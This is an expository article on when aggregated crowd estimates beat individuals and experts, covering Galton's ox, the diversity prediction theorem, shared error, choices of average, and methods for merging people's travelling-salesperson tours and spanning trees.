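# When Crowds Beat Experts at Combinatorial and Pricing Tasks

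## What it means for a crowd to beat an expert

When many people answer the same question separately, a single answer computed from all of theirs is often more accurate than most of the individual answers. This statistical regularity is called the wisdom of the crowd. The *crowd* is the set of people whose answers are combined, and they need not meet or know of one another. The combined answer is the *aggregate*. Researchers first studied the effect using questions with a single number as the answer, such as the weight of an animal. Later work extends it to combinatorial problems, whose answers consist of many parts that must fit together, such as the shortest route through a set of cities or the right order of a list. It also extends the effect to prices, including contestants' bids on the American television game show The Price Is Right.

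The most famous example of crowd wisdom does not support the claim that crowds beat experts. Popular accounts often make that claim, which is stronger than the finding itself.

### Galton's ox

Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, paid sixpence for a card on which they guessed what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, about 800 in all, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and sorted the other 787 by weight guessed. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the middle guess was 1,207 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%.

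The *median* is the middle value of an ordered list. The *mean* is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the voters would reject any other value as too high or too low. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) uses the same contest to illustrate that extreme guesses also affect the median less. If a few visitors had guessed zero or a million pounds, the median would have stayed the same, while the mean could have changed a lot.

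Galton's published figures contain small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found a median guess of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb, a difference of 11 lb. The mean of all 787 guesses was 1,197 lb, the same as the true weight.

Galton compared the median with the true weight and with the spread of individual guesses. Half of the guesses fell between about 1,162 and 1,236 lb, so a guess drawn at random was likely to be much further off than the median. His table of percentiles implies that only about one guess in ten was closer to the true weight than the median was. But Wallis notes that one visitor guessed exactly 1,197 lb, which beat the median and tied with the mean.

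Galton could not compare the crowd with experts, because the cards did not record who was one. He knew that butchers and farmers had entered. In *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, a letter to the journal that had printed Galton's article, Perry-Coste (1907) suspected that they were the great majority. Judging the meat on a living animal was part of their trade, and he mentioned a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who already did it better than his father. If Perry-Coste was right, Galton had mistaken the judgment of experts for that of the general public. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that the guesses at both extremes were too wild. But he conceded that he had no facts to test this, and proposed that future cards include a line for "Occupation".

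Later retellings have added the missing comparison. *The motor Wisdom of the Crowd* describes Galton's average as far more accurate than a highly skilled farmer, though his article mentions no such farmer. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* describes it as better than any individual's best guess, which is impossible because the winning guess was exactly right.

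### Four standards of success

Much of the confusion comes from using "beats" in four senses. An aggregate may have a smaller error than:

- the *average member*, meaning that its error is below the average of the individual errors;
- the *majority of members*, meaning that it is closer to the truth than more than half of them;
- the *best member*, the person in the crowd who turned out most accurate, whom nobody can name until the answers have been scored;
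- an *expert*, someone whom an observer could have picked out as more accurate before the answer was known, from a record, training or consistent performance.

Suppose five people guess the price of a blender that sells for $100, and their guesses are $60, $80, $95, $101 and $204. The $95 guess comes from a kitchenware chain's buyer, who has a long record of accurate pricing. The $101 guess comes from a student who has never bought a blender and got lucky. The mean of the five guesses is $108, which is $8 too high.

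| Standard | What the mean's $8 error must beat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | $34, the average of the five errors | Passes |
| Majority of members | At least three of the errors $40, $20, $5, $1 and $104 | Passes, beating three |
| Best member | $1, the student's error | Fails |
| Expert | $5, the buyer's error | Fails |

The crowd did better than most people in it, but a shop owner who wanted to know the price would still have done better to ask the buyer. The result also depends on how the guesses are combined. The median is $95, the same as the buyer's guess, so with the median the crowd ties with the expert and loses only to the student. In a fair test, researchers therefore choose how to combine the guesses before anyone looks at the true price.

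The average-member standard is the easiest to meet. When a crowd estimates a single number, arithmetic guarantees that the error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the members. The mean can still be less accurate than most of them. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, describe a forecast of American economic output in which about 85% of 39 economists were more accurate than the mean, because four had made wildly wrong predictions. The mean still met the standard because those four predictions also greatly increased the average individual error. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the members.

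A crowd of forecasters is not guaranteed to beat its best member, and in practice it rarely does. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, examined 15,455 forecasting contests from a long-running survey of professional economists, with about 35 participants in each on average. The mean forecast beat a majority of the participants in 67% of contests, but it beat all of them in only 1.5%. The median forecast beat all of them in 2.6%. The crowd's error was about 20%, slightly lower than the 22% for a forecaster picked at random but higher than the 15% for the winner of each contest.

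Lay crowds show a similar pattern, though there is much less evidence. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari cite three experiments in which people guessed how many candies a jar held, how long a paper strip was and how many pages a book had. The crowd's mean was off by 16.5%, 1.8% and 28.4%, while the best individual guesses were off by 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%. The two authors attribute the crowd's reputation to selective attention, since people retell successes like the ox and forget failures like the candy jar. That seems a fair criticism of the anecdotes, but the crowd still beat most participants in at least two of the experiments. Reia and Fontanari put the chance that a random participant beats the crowd at only 15% for the paper strip and 38% for the book.

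How often the best member beats the crowd also depends on how many questions are scored. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) asked nearly 2,000 people online 1,000 questions on 50 topics. The crowd's answer ranked, on average, at about the 65th percentile of its members for accuracy on single questions, and at about the 85th over a topic of 20 questions. Individuals who did very well on one question often did badly on another, while the crowd was more consistent. "Best member" can mean the winner of one question, who may owe a lot to luck, or the person with the best total over many, who probably owes less.

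Unlike the best-member standard, the expert standard requires choosing the person in advance. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) describes Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate member of a newspaper's panel of roughly 50 economists in the second half of 2005. Over the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Being the best member in one period did not make him an expert in the sense used here.

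An aggregate that loses to the best member may still beat anyone an observer could have picked beforehand, and then the crowd is the better source of advice. According to the abstract of *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), the average often beats the person whom a group regards as most knowledgeable. But some differences in skill are large and easy to see. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, where the diners should ask for a doctor rather than take a poll. More generally, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, following a single expert may be worthwhile when the members of a crowd differ widely in expertise.

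### Why some errors cancel and others do not

Three more terms describe what makes a crowd's answers worth combining. Answers are *independent* if each person gives one without knowing anyone else's. The people whose cards Galton studied roughly met this condition because they wrote their guesses separately, although farmers who had discussed their guesses after earlier shows would have judged in similar ways.

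Those common habits can produce *shared error*, also called bias, which is the part of people's error that is in the same direction. If all five people guessing the blender's price had last year's cheaper model in mind, every guess would be too low by a similar amount, and so would the mean. Adding more people with the same misconception would not help. Independence does not remove shared error either, because people who never speak to one another may have read the same advertisement.

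*Diversity* here means how widely the individual answers spread around their own average, whatever the backgrounds of the people who gave them. In the blender case the spread is wide and guesses fall on both sides of the true price, so the $60 and the $204 partly offset each other. Without the $204 guess, the mean of the other four would be $84, twice as far from the true price as the mean of all five. A terrible answer can improve an average if it errs in the opposite direction from the rest, though nobody could know that before seeing the price.

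### Answers that cannot simply be averaged

Guesses of an ox's weight can always be averaged, but averaging rankings may not produce a ranking. If three people order events A, B and C by date as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each event's average position is second, so the averages give no order. Taking the most common answer often fails too. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, Steyvers, Lee and colleagues asked 78 students to order ten items in each of 17 tasks. In eight of the tasks, no two students gave the same order, so there was no most common answer.

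Routes and networks are also difficult to combine because the parts of each answer constrain one another. The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every city once. The minimum spanning tree problem is to connect a set of points into one network with the least total length of line. Two tours cannot be averaged the way $80 and $100 average to $90. Keeping every link that most people drew can fail too, because it may leave one city with three links and another with none. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Combinatorial Problems*, Yi, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) therefore needed a method that always returns a valid tour or network.

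Even with plain numbers, combining estimates one quantity at a time can give an inconsistent result if the quantities depend on one another. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who each estimate a country's number of workers, its output per worker and its total output. For each expert, the first two figures multiply to give the third. The median estimates are 26 million workers and €106,000 per worker, which implies a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. Taking means instead of medians also produces a mismatch.

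Bids in a competition are easy to average, but a bid need not state what the bidder believes. On The Price Is Right, the contestant who comes closest without going over the price wins. Suppose three contestants have bid $700, $750 and $800, and the last contestant thinks the prize costs about $1,000. A bid of $801 wins at any price from $801 upwards, so it is a much better move than $1,000, even though it is well below what the contestant thinks the prize costs. The mean of the four bids would therefore mix beliefs with tactics. Researchers want to combine the *latent knowledge* behind the bids, meaning what each person believes about the price, which they have to infer from how people bid.

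### Which comparison the studies make

Researchers define "wisdom of the crowd" differently. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019), in *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, define it as an aggregate that often predicts better than experts or even the best individual forecast. Yi and colleagues define it in their abstract as doing better than the majority of individuals. A reader who applies the stronger definition to a study that used the weaker one will overstate what the study found.

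Most research on routes and prices compares the crowd with its own members. Yi and colleagues compared their combined routes and networks with the shortest possible solution and with the solutions of their 101 participants, reporting the average, the best, and how many people did better or worse. They had no separate group of professional route planners. For rankings, Steyvers and colleagues used a demanding version of the best-member standard, the student with the best score over all 17 tasks, but that student was one of the 78 undergraduates. Simoiu and colleagues included questions about the prices of Amazon products and scored the crowd by its percentile among the people who answered. The research on The Price Is Right compares aggregates with the show's players, not with professional buyers or appraisers.

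These studies can therefore show that a crowd beats its average member, most of its members or its best member. Showing that it beats experts requires separate evidence. Researchers would have to choose the experts beforehand, give them the same problems under the same conditions, and score both sides against the truth. Even a comparison that includes professionals may not meet these requirements. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* describes research in which politically balanced groups of laypeople, some as small as 20, rated news content much as professional fact-checkers did. A crowd scored against the professionals' ratings can at best match them. A quiz show allows a more direct comparison because its questions have known answers. *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects* cites figures of 91% correct for studio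 audiences and 65% for the experts whom contestants consulted.

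## How averaging numbers cancels error

A few lines of algebra prove that a crowd's mean never does worse than its average member. Scott Page, a social scientist who studies diversity in groups, named this result the *diversity prediction theorem*. It uses squared errors, which are errors multiplied by themselves. Squaring makes overestimates and underestimates both positive and gives large errors extra weight.

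### The diversity prediction theorem

Four people guess the price of a prize that costs $100. Their guesses are $60, $90, $110 and $120, and the mean is $95.

| Guess | Error | Squared error | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | −40 | 1,600 | −35 | 1,225 |
| $90 | −10 | 100 | −5 | 25 |
| $110 | +10 | 100 | +15 | 225 |
| $120 | +20 | 400 | +25 | 625 |
| Average | −5 | 550 | 0 | 525 |

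The average squared error of the four people is 550. Their diversity, the average squared distance from their own mean, is 525. The mean misses by $5, so its squared error is 25, which is 550 − 525. The same relation holds for any set of numbers:

squared error of the average = average squared individual error − diversity

To see why, write g for one person's guess, c for the crowd's mean and G for the truth. The person's error, g − G, is the sum of two distances, (g − c) and (c − G). Squaring the sum gives

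(g − G)² = (g − c)² + 2(g − c)(c − G) + (c − G)².

Averaging this equation over everyone removes the middle term, because distances from a mean always add up to zero and (c − G) is the same for each person. The left side becomes the average individual error, and the right side becomes diversity plus the crowd's squared error. Romaniega notes in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) that this is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, with the average individual error as the square of the triangle's longest side.

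Diversity is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. Errors cancel in the everyday sense only when some guesses are too high and others too low. If the true value is $100 and two people guess $60 and $80, their mean of $70 is $30 too low, which is also the average of their $40 and $20 misses. The squared error still falls, from an average of 1,000 for the two guesses to 900 for their mean, because squaring gives the larger miss more weight.

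The proof holds whatever people know, so it does not guarantee an accurate crowd. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, compare two imaginary crowds of three. The errors are 12, −14 and 3 in the first crowd, and 0, −2 and 1 in the second. In both crowds, the mean is off by a third of a unit. Averaging reduces the average squared error by 116.22 in the first crowd and by 1.56 in the second, but the first reduction is larger only because that crowd's individual estimates were much worse.

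### Why more diversity does not always help

A more diverse crowd is not necessarily more accurate. The theorem subtracts diversity from the average individual error, so greater diversity reduces the crowd's error if that average stays fixed. But both quantities are calculated from the same guesses, and changing a guess usually changes both.

If the $60 guess in the example becomes $20, diversity rises from 525 to 1,525. The mean falls to $85, and its squared error rises from 25 to 225. If the $120 guess becomes $140 instead, diversity rises from 525 to 850 and the mean is exactly right. Romaniega gives a two-person example in which diversity more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold.

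A crowd can go badly wrong even when its members are very diverse, if their average error is much larger than their diversity. Page said otherwise in a lecture that Romaniega quotes, claiming that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its members are wrong on average and also alike. But in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, he correctly warns that choosing the most diverse three people from a class makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

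Data on actual guesses offer little support for the idea that groups with more diverse guesses have more accurate means. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, ran the candy-jar, paper-strip and book experiments mentioned earlier, with 105 students guessing the candies and 139 guessing the other two. To test this idea, they drew 10,000 random subgroups at each of several sizes from the candy and strip guesses. For the candies, the correlation between diversity and error was close to zero at every size. For the strip, it ranged from 0.28 in groups of 10 to −0.11 in groups of 60. These subgroups share many members, so they are weaker evidence than separate crowds would be.

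Reia and Fontanari treated each survey of professional economists as a separate crowd, with about 200 surveys at each of three forecasting ranges. The more the economists disagreed about economic output, the larger the crowd's error tended to be, with correlations of 0.31, 0.25 and 0.14 from the shortest range to the longest. The same pattern appeared, more strongly, when they replaced the economists with simulated unbiased forecasters, because the mean of widely scattered guesses can miss by more through chance alone. The correlations therefore don't mean that disagreement harmed the forecasts.

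### Why adding people stops helping

The theorem describes guesses that people have already made. To predict what a larger crowd would gain, one needs a formula for the expected error. Suppose that n people each have the same bias b, that their errors vary around b with a standard deviation (a typical distance) of σ, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error is no guide to another's, and 1 means that they err identically. The expected squared error of the mean is then

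b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The bracketed expression comes from the variance of a sum of n errors, which contains n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing that variance by n² gives the variance of the mean.

The table shows typical errors for price guesses with no bias, a σ of $30 and a correlation of 0.3. Each typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

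| Number of people | Expected squared error | Typical error | Typical error if ρ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 10 | 333 | $18.25 | $9.49 |
| 100 | 276.3 | $16.62 | $3.00 |
| Very large | 270 | $16.43 | Close to $0 |

Going from one person to ten reduces the squared error by 567. Adding more people, however many, reduces it by at most another 63 in total. If the errors were independent, the error would keep falling, and a hundred people would bring the typical error down to $3.

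Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of panels and committees, gives that number as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, ten people are equivalent to 2.7 independent people, and an unlimited crowd is equivalent to 3.3. Arbuzov's example is a panel of twelve evaluators whose training was so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

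Bias and correlation are both forms of shared error, and they can be told apart only over a series of questions. If everyone remembers last year's prices, every guess is too low every time, and the error includes all of b² however large the crowd is. If everyone shops at the same store, which is expensive for blenders and cheap for toasters, their guesses tend to be too high for blenders and too low for toasters. Those errors are correlated but have no overall bias.

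The formula also settles much of the argument about diversity by showing that its effect on a crowd's accuracy depends on its source. Ten people with a σ of 30 and a correlation of 0.3 have an expected diversity of 567. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 raises diversity to 729 and cuts the expected squared error of the mean from 333 to 171, because people's mistakes are less alike. Raising σ to 34 instead produces about the same diversity but increases the expected squared error to 428, because people make bigger mistakes.

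In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) work out a more general version in which each person has their own bias, spread and correlations with the others. They conclude that the most useful crowds have negatively correlated members rather than independent ones, so that one person tends to guess high when another guesses low. Adding a less skilled person can therefore improve the average if their errors tend to run opposite to everyone else's, but whoever assembles the crowd needs people's past answers to identify such a person.

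Shared error seems to be large in practice. Reia and Fontanari examined 8,650 sets of economists' forecasts and found that the crowd beat most of its members in 66.8% of them. When they replaced the forecasts with simulated guesses that were independent, unbiased and as spread out as the real ones, that figure rose to 99.8%. In 85% of cases, the real mean missed by more than independent, unbiased errors would plausibly produce.

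The candy jar held 636 candies, but the mean of all 105 guesses was 531. Nobre and Fontanari calculated how often the mean of a random subgroup would come within 5% of the true number. Groups of five had the best chance, 14%, and a single guess was more likely to come that close than the mean of 20 or more. The means of larger groups clustered near 531, while a small group could still be right by luck. The expected squared error keeps falling as a group grows, however, so this result is no reason to prefer small crowds in general. For the paper strip, where the shared error was under 2%, larger groups also came within 5% more often.

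### Mean, median or geometric mean

Many quantities can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. An uninformed guess at a city's population can be too low by at most the whole population, but it can be a thousand times too high. Guesses about such quantities are usually skewed, with most of them low and a few so large that they dominate the arithmetic mean.

One way to limit the effect of extreme guesses is to use the median. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (2016) defines it as the answer with the smallest total distance to everyone's answers, a definition that also works for answers more complicated than single numbers. The mean minimises the total squared distance instead, so one extreme guess can move it a long way.

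Another remedy is the *geometric mean*, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting the result back. For guesses of 10, 100 and 1,000, the geometric mean is 100 and the arithmetic mean is 370. Errors on the logarithmic scale are ratios, so a guess of half the true value counts as just as wrong as a guess of double.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, show how much this choice can matter. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions. The students sat in separate cubicles and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth. Their first answers were independent, but they later revised them, in some conditions after seeing other people's.

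| Question | Truth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss population density, people per km² | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Growth in Zurich's population, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Registered murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Registered rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
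| Registered assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The arithmetic mean of the population-density guesses was more than fourteen times the truth, while the geometric mean and the median were both less than 30% too low. Across all the questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer in only 21.3% of cases. When guesses and truth were both converted to logarithms, the mean was closer in 77.1% of cases. Taking logarithms changes how error is measured as well as how the guesses are averaged, so not all of the improvement comes from better averaging.

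This is consistent with the diversity prediction theorem, because the huge guesses raised the average individual squared error even more than the crowd's squared error. The theorem also holds for the logarithms of the guesses, and on that scale the crowd beats most of its members.

The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly with the spread of the guesses. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) gives the formulas for log-normal guesses, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The mean is e^(s²/2) times the median, where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, so it is 1.6 times the median when s is 1 and 7.4 times when s is 2. The geometric mean of log-normal guesses equals the median in theory, and the two were close on most of the Zurich questions. *Crowd control* (2020) favours the median, because the logarithms of real estimates usually have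 a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Lorenz and colleagues also had to drop one answer of zero to use the geometric mean, because zero has no logarithm.

Neither the geometric mean nor the median removes error that the estimates share. Both were too low on all six Zurich questions, and by more than half on the questions about the border and the rapes. *Crowd control* reports a similar tendency in an earlier set of estimates, where the median was roughly the true value raised to the power 0.9. At that rate, the median is about 63 when the true value is 100, and about 4,000 when it is 10,000.

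When most people guess too low, a few large overestimates can make the mean more accurate. Yeung (2014), in *A hierarchical Bayesian model for improving wisdom of the crowd aggregation*, asked 101 Americans to estimate the populations of 20 metropolitan areas. The arithmetic mean was off by 26% on average and beat all but two of the participants. The median was off by 58%, and the geometric mean did worse still. Yeung had expected the median to be the most accurate. The most likely explanation is that most guesses were far too low and the largest ones pulled the mean up towards the truth. If so, the mean did well by luck, and this result is no reason to trust it next time.

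When guesses are spread fairly evenly around their centre, the mean and the median are close, so the choice between them matters much less. The mean is a sensible default for quantities with natural limits, such as percentages, and the median or the geometric mean is a sensible default when people may be wrong about the order of magnitude. Whether to give some people's answers more weight is a separate decision that depends on knowing who is more accurate.

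### Averaging one person's guesses

If averaging works by cancelling errors that differ, it should also help a little when one person answers the same question twice. Averaging can reduce the part of the error that changes between attempts. The rest comes from the person's beliefs and recurs each time, so the correlation between the guesses in the formula is high and the gain is small.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. Participants answered all eight and were then asked, without warning, to answer them again, some immediately and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 471 students who gave their second answers immediately and 140 who gave them after three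 weeks. They published their design and analysis plan before collecting data. The table gives the mean squared errors in both experiments.

| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

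The average was more accurate than either guess in all four groups. Second guesses were worse than first guesses, so people had not looked up the answers in between. The improvement was small. In the replication's immediate group, the typical error fell from about 24.3 percentage points for the first guess to 23.3 for the average.

A delay between the two guesses should help, because people partly forget their first guess, which makes the second more independent of it. The evidence is mixed. In Vul and Pashler's data, the gain over the first guess was significantly larger after three weeks, but the gain over the second guess was not. Steegen and colleagues found the reverse.

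Asking another person works much better than asking the same person again. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) found in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* that averaging even a large number of one person's estimates is hardly ever better than averaging two estimates from different people.

Fiechter and Kornell measured both kinds of averaging on the same task. They showed 63 people boxes of 50 to 100 stars for two seconds each and asked how many there were. Each person saw six quantities ten times each, in new arrangements. Fiechter and Kornell then split the squared error, as in the formula above, into a part that shrinks as guesses accumulate and a part that remains. A single guess was typically off by about 37%. By their estimates, averaging unlimited guesses from one person would reduce this to about 30%, and averaging across people would reduce it to about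 21%.

In a second experiment, 62 new participants did twelve practice rounds with the right answers before the test. Their single guesses were much better, typically off by about 16%, but each person gave nearly the same answer every time. Fiechter and Kornell found strong evidence that averaging one trained person's guesses did not improve accuracy. The trained people still differed from one another, and averaging across them would reduce the typical error to about 5%. Twelve practice rounds give people little expertise, so the result may not apply to those with years of experience.

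## Combining many people's routes and networks

A route consists of separate links, so combining many people's routes can cancel their errors even though routes cannot be averaged like prices. Someone who draws a poor route usually gets most of the links right, and other people tend to make mistakes on different links. A method that keeps the links people agree on can therefore produce a better route than most of the individual ones, and sometimes better than all of them.

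### Two problems with many parts

An answer to the travelling salesperson problem is a closed tour that visits every city once, so every city has exactly two links. In the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the shortest network connecting all the points, a point can have any number of links. The shortest network never contains a loop, because removing one link from a loop shortens the network and leaves every point connected. A connected network without loops is a *spanning tree*, and on n points it has n − 1 links.

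Checking every possible answer is practical only for the smallest cases. There are (n − 1)!/2 different tours of n cities, which is 181,440 for 10 cities and about 10²² for 24. Thirty points allow about 4 × 10³⁰ tours and about 2 × 10⁴¹ trees. The shortest tree is still easier to find than the shortest tour, because a simple rule always finds it. Nobody knows a method that guarantees the shortest tour for every set of cities without the computing time becoming unmanageable as cities are added.

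People can draw good solutions to the travelling salesperson problem by eye. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, collected 20.8 million tours from 1,107 players of an online game in China. The average tour was 6% longer than the shortest possible one for 10 cities and 11% longer for 24, and players took 3.5 to 8.7 seconds. A talk abstract, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), reports that people come within 10% of the shortest length on problems of up to 120 points.

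Researchers call this measure the *percentage above optimal*:

100 × (length of the answer ÷ shortest possible length − 1).

A tour of 55 cm is 10% above optimal if the shortest possible tour is 50 cm.

### What the combining program could see

Yi and colleagues used answers from an earlier study of intelligence, in which 101 people each drew three trees and three tours, on 30, 60 and 90 randomly placed points. They worked at a computer, could connect the points in any order, and saw after each problem how far their answer was from the shortest. Their answers were independent. In an earlier analysis of the same trees, *Wisdom of the Crowds in Minimum Spanning Tree Problems* (2010), Yi, Steyvers and colleagues report that no two people drew the same tree on any of the three problems, so there was no most common answer to adopt.

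The program that combined the answers had data only on which points each person had linked. It had no access to the points' locations or the links' lengths, and it could not measure a candidate answer until it had chosen one. A program with that information could have computed a short route without people's answers, but this one lacked it, so anything good in the combined answer had to come from the crowd.

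### Merging trees link by link

The main method in the study is called *local decomposition*. For trees, it has three steps:

1. Record the share of people who drew each possible link. The table of these shares is the *agreement matrix*.
2. Give each link a cost of 1 minus its agreement, so that popular links are cheap.
3. Find the spanning tree with the lowest total cost.

Suppose towns A, B, C and D lie in that order along a straight road, each a mile from the next. Three people draw networks to connect them. The first draws AB, BC and BD; the second draws AB, AC and CD; and the third draws BC, CD and AD.

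| Link | Drawn by | Agreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | First, second | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| BC | First, third | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| CD | Second, third | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| AC | Second | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| AD | Third | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| BD | First | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lowest-cost tree is AB, BC and CD, with a total cost of 1, while each person's own tree costs 4/3. Nobody drew this tree, but it is also the shortest, at 3 miles compared with 4, 4 and 5 for the three people's trees. Each person drew one wasteful link, but no two people drew the same one, so no wasteful link got more than one vote. Merging, like averaging, does not remove errors that everyone shares. If all three people had connected D to B instead of C, the aggregate would have included the link BD.

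The program uses Prim's algorithm to find the tree with the lowest total weight. It starts at any point and repeatedly adds the lowest-weight link between a connected point and an unconnected one. Starting from A, it adds AB, then BC, then CD. This method always finds a tree with the lowest total weight. If a tree lacked the lowest-weight link out of the connected group, adding that link would create a loop containing another link out of the group with at least as much weight. Removing that other link would leave a tree whose total weight was no higher.

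Every spanning tree has n − 1 links, so its total weight is n − 1 minus its total agreement. The tree with the lowest total weight is therefore the one that shares the most links with people's trees, summed over everyone.

Such a tree is likely to be short if people choose the same good links but different bad ones. This was true of the 101 participants. The more links a person's trees shared with other people's, the shorter that person's trees were, with a correlation of −0.96 between agreement and percentage above optimal. Yi and colleagues also found that the shortest possible trees agreed with people's trees more than any participant's did. In the much larger Chinese data set, Yan and colleagues found that the shortest tour shared 58% of its links with a typical person's tour, while a randomly chosen person's tour shared only 50%.

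### Why tours need a curved cost

The links of a tour constrain one another more tightly, because each city must have exactly two and all the links must form a single loop. To find the tour with the lowest total weight, Yi and colleagues used a standard program that starts with one tour and repeatedly replaces small sets of links with sets of lower weight. The program is not guaranteed to find the best tour on very large problems, but it does so consistently on problems of this size.

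For trees, the exact weights of the links do not matter. Prim's algorithm only checks which of two links has the lower weight, so any rule that gives more popular links lower weights leads to the same tree. The sizes of the weights do matter for a tour, because choosing a popular link in one place may force an unpopular one somewhere else, and the program has to add up the weights to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

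Suppose two candidate tours differ in only two links. One tour uses a link that 95% of people drew and a link that nobody drew. The other uses two links, each drawn by 45% of people. If a link's penalty is 1 minus the proportion of people who drew it, the first pair totals 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 and the second 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. The program would choose the tour with the link that nobody drew, which may run across the whole map.

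The remedy is to bend the line that turns agreement into cost. The formula is

cost = 1 − I⁻¹ₐ(b₁, b₂),

where a is the link's agreement and I⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, a standard family of S-shaped curves. The numbers b₁ and b₂ set the shape. When both are 1, the line is straight. Raising b₁ makes the first few votes for a link reduce its cost more, which penalises links that almost nobody drew. Raising b₂ does the same for the last few votes, which rewards links that almost everybody drew. With both set to 3, the first pair in the example costs 0.19 + 1 = 1.19 and the second 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06, so the program now avoids the link that nobody drew.

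The curve made a large difference in an earlier experiment with different people and problems. In *Wisdom of the Crowds in Traveling Salesman Problems*, Yi, Steyvers and colleagues merged the tours of 83 volunteers at the University of Adelaide on seven problems of 30 cities each. They had left out three other problems because so many volunteers had found the shortest tour. The merging method also found the shortest tour on those three.

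| Seven-problem average | Percentage above optimal | Volunteers who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Merged tours, straight cost | 2.792 | 14 of 83 |
| Merged tours, curved cost (b₁ = b₂ = 3) | 0.830 | None |
| Best volunteer | 1.718 | – |
| Average volunteer | 5.041 | – |

On three of the seven problems, the program with the straight cost chose a link that no volunteer had drawn, and all three tours were worse than the median volunteer's or close to it. On one of these problems, using the curve instead reduced the merged tour from 6.95% above optimal to 0.16%. On another, the merged tour was still 3.3% above optimal with the curve, and 22 volunteers had done better.

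### Picking the most typical answer

A simpler method, which Yi and colleagues call *global similarity*, selects the member's answer that shares the most links with everyone else's. This answer is always a valid tree or tour, and selecting it requires no cost function, but it can never beat the best member's answer to the same problem. In the example of the four towns, each person's tree shares exactly one link with each of the others, so the method cannot choose between them, and it cannot produce the better tree that nobody drew.

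For trees, both methods maximize total agreement, but local decomposition searches all possible trees and global similarity searches only those that people drew. The merged tree therefore always has at least as much agreement as the most typical one, though it isn't necessarily shorter.

### How the crowd did

The table gives the results as percentages above optimal. The numbers in brackets are how many of the 101 participants did better than the aggregate.

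| Problem | Average person | Best person | Merged links | Most typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 30 points | 5.672 | 0.000 | 0.059 (1) | 0.288 (3) |
| Tree, 60 points | 6.010 | 0.037 | 1.410 (21) | 1.042 (11) |
| Tree, 90 points | 6.533 | 0.235 | 0.310 (1) | 1.029 (7) |
| **All three trees** | 6.072 | 0.644 | 0.593 (0) | 0.786 (2) |
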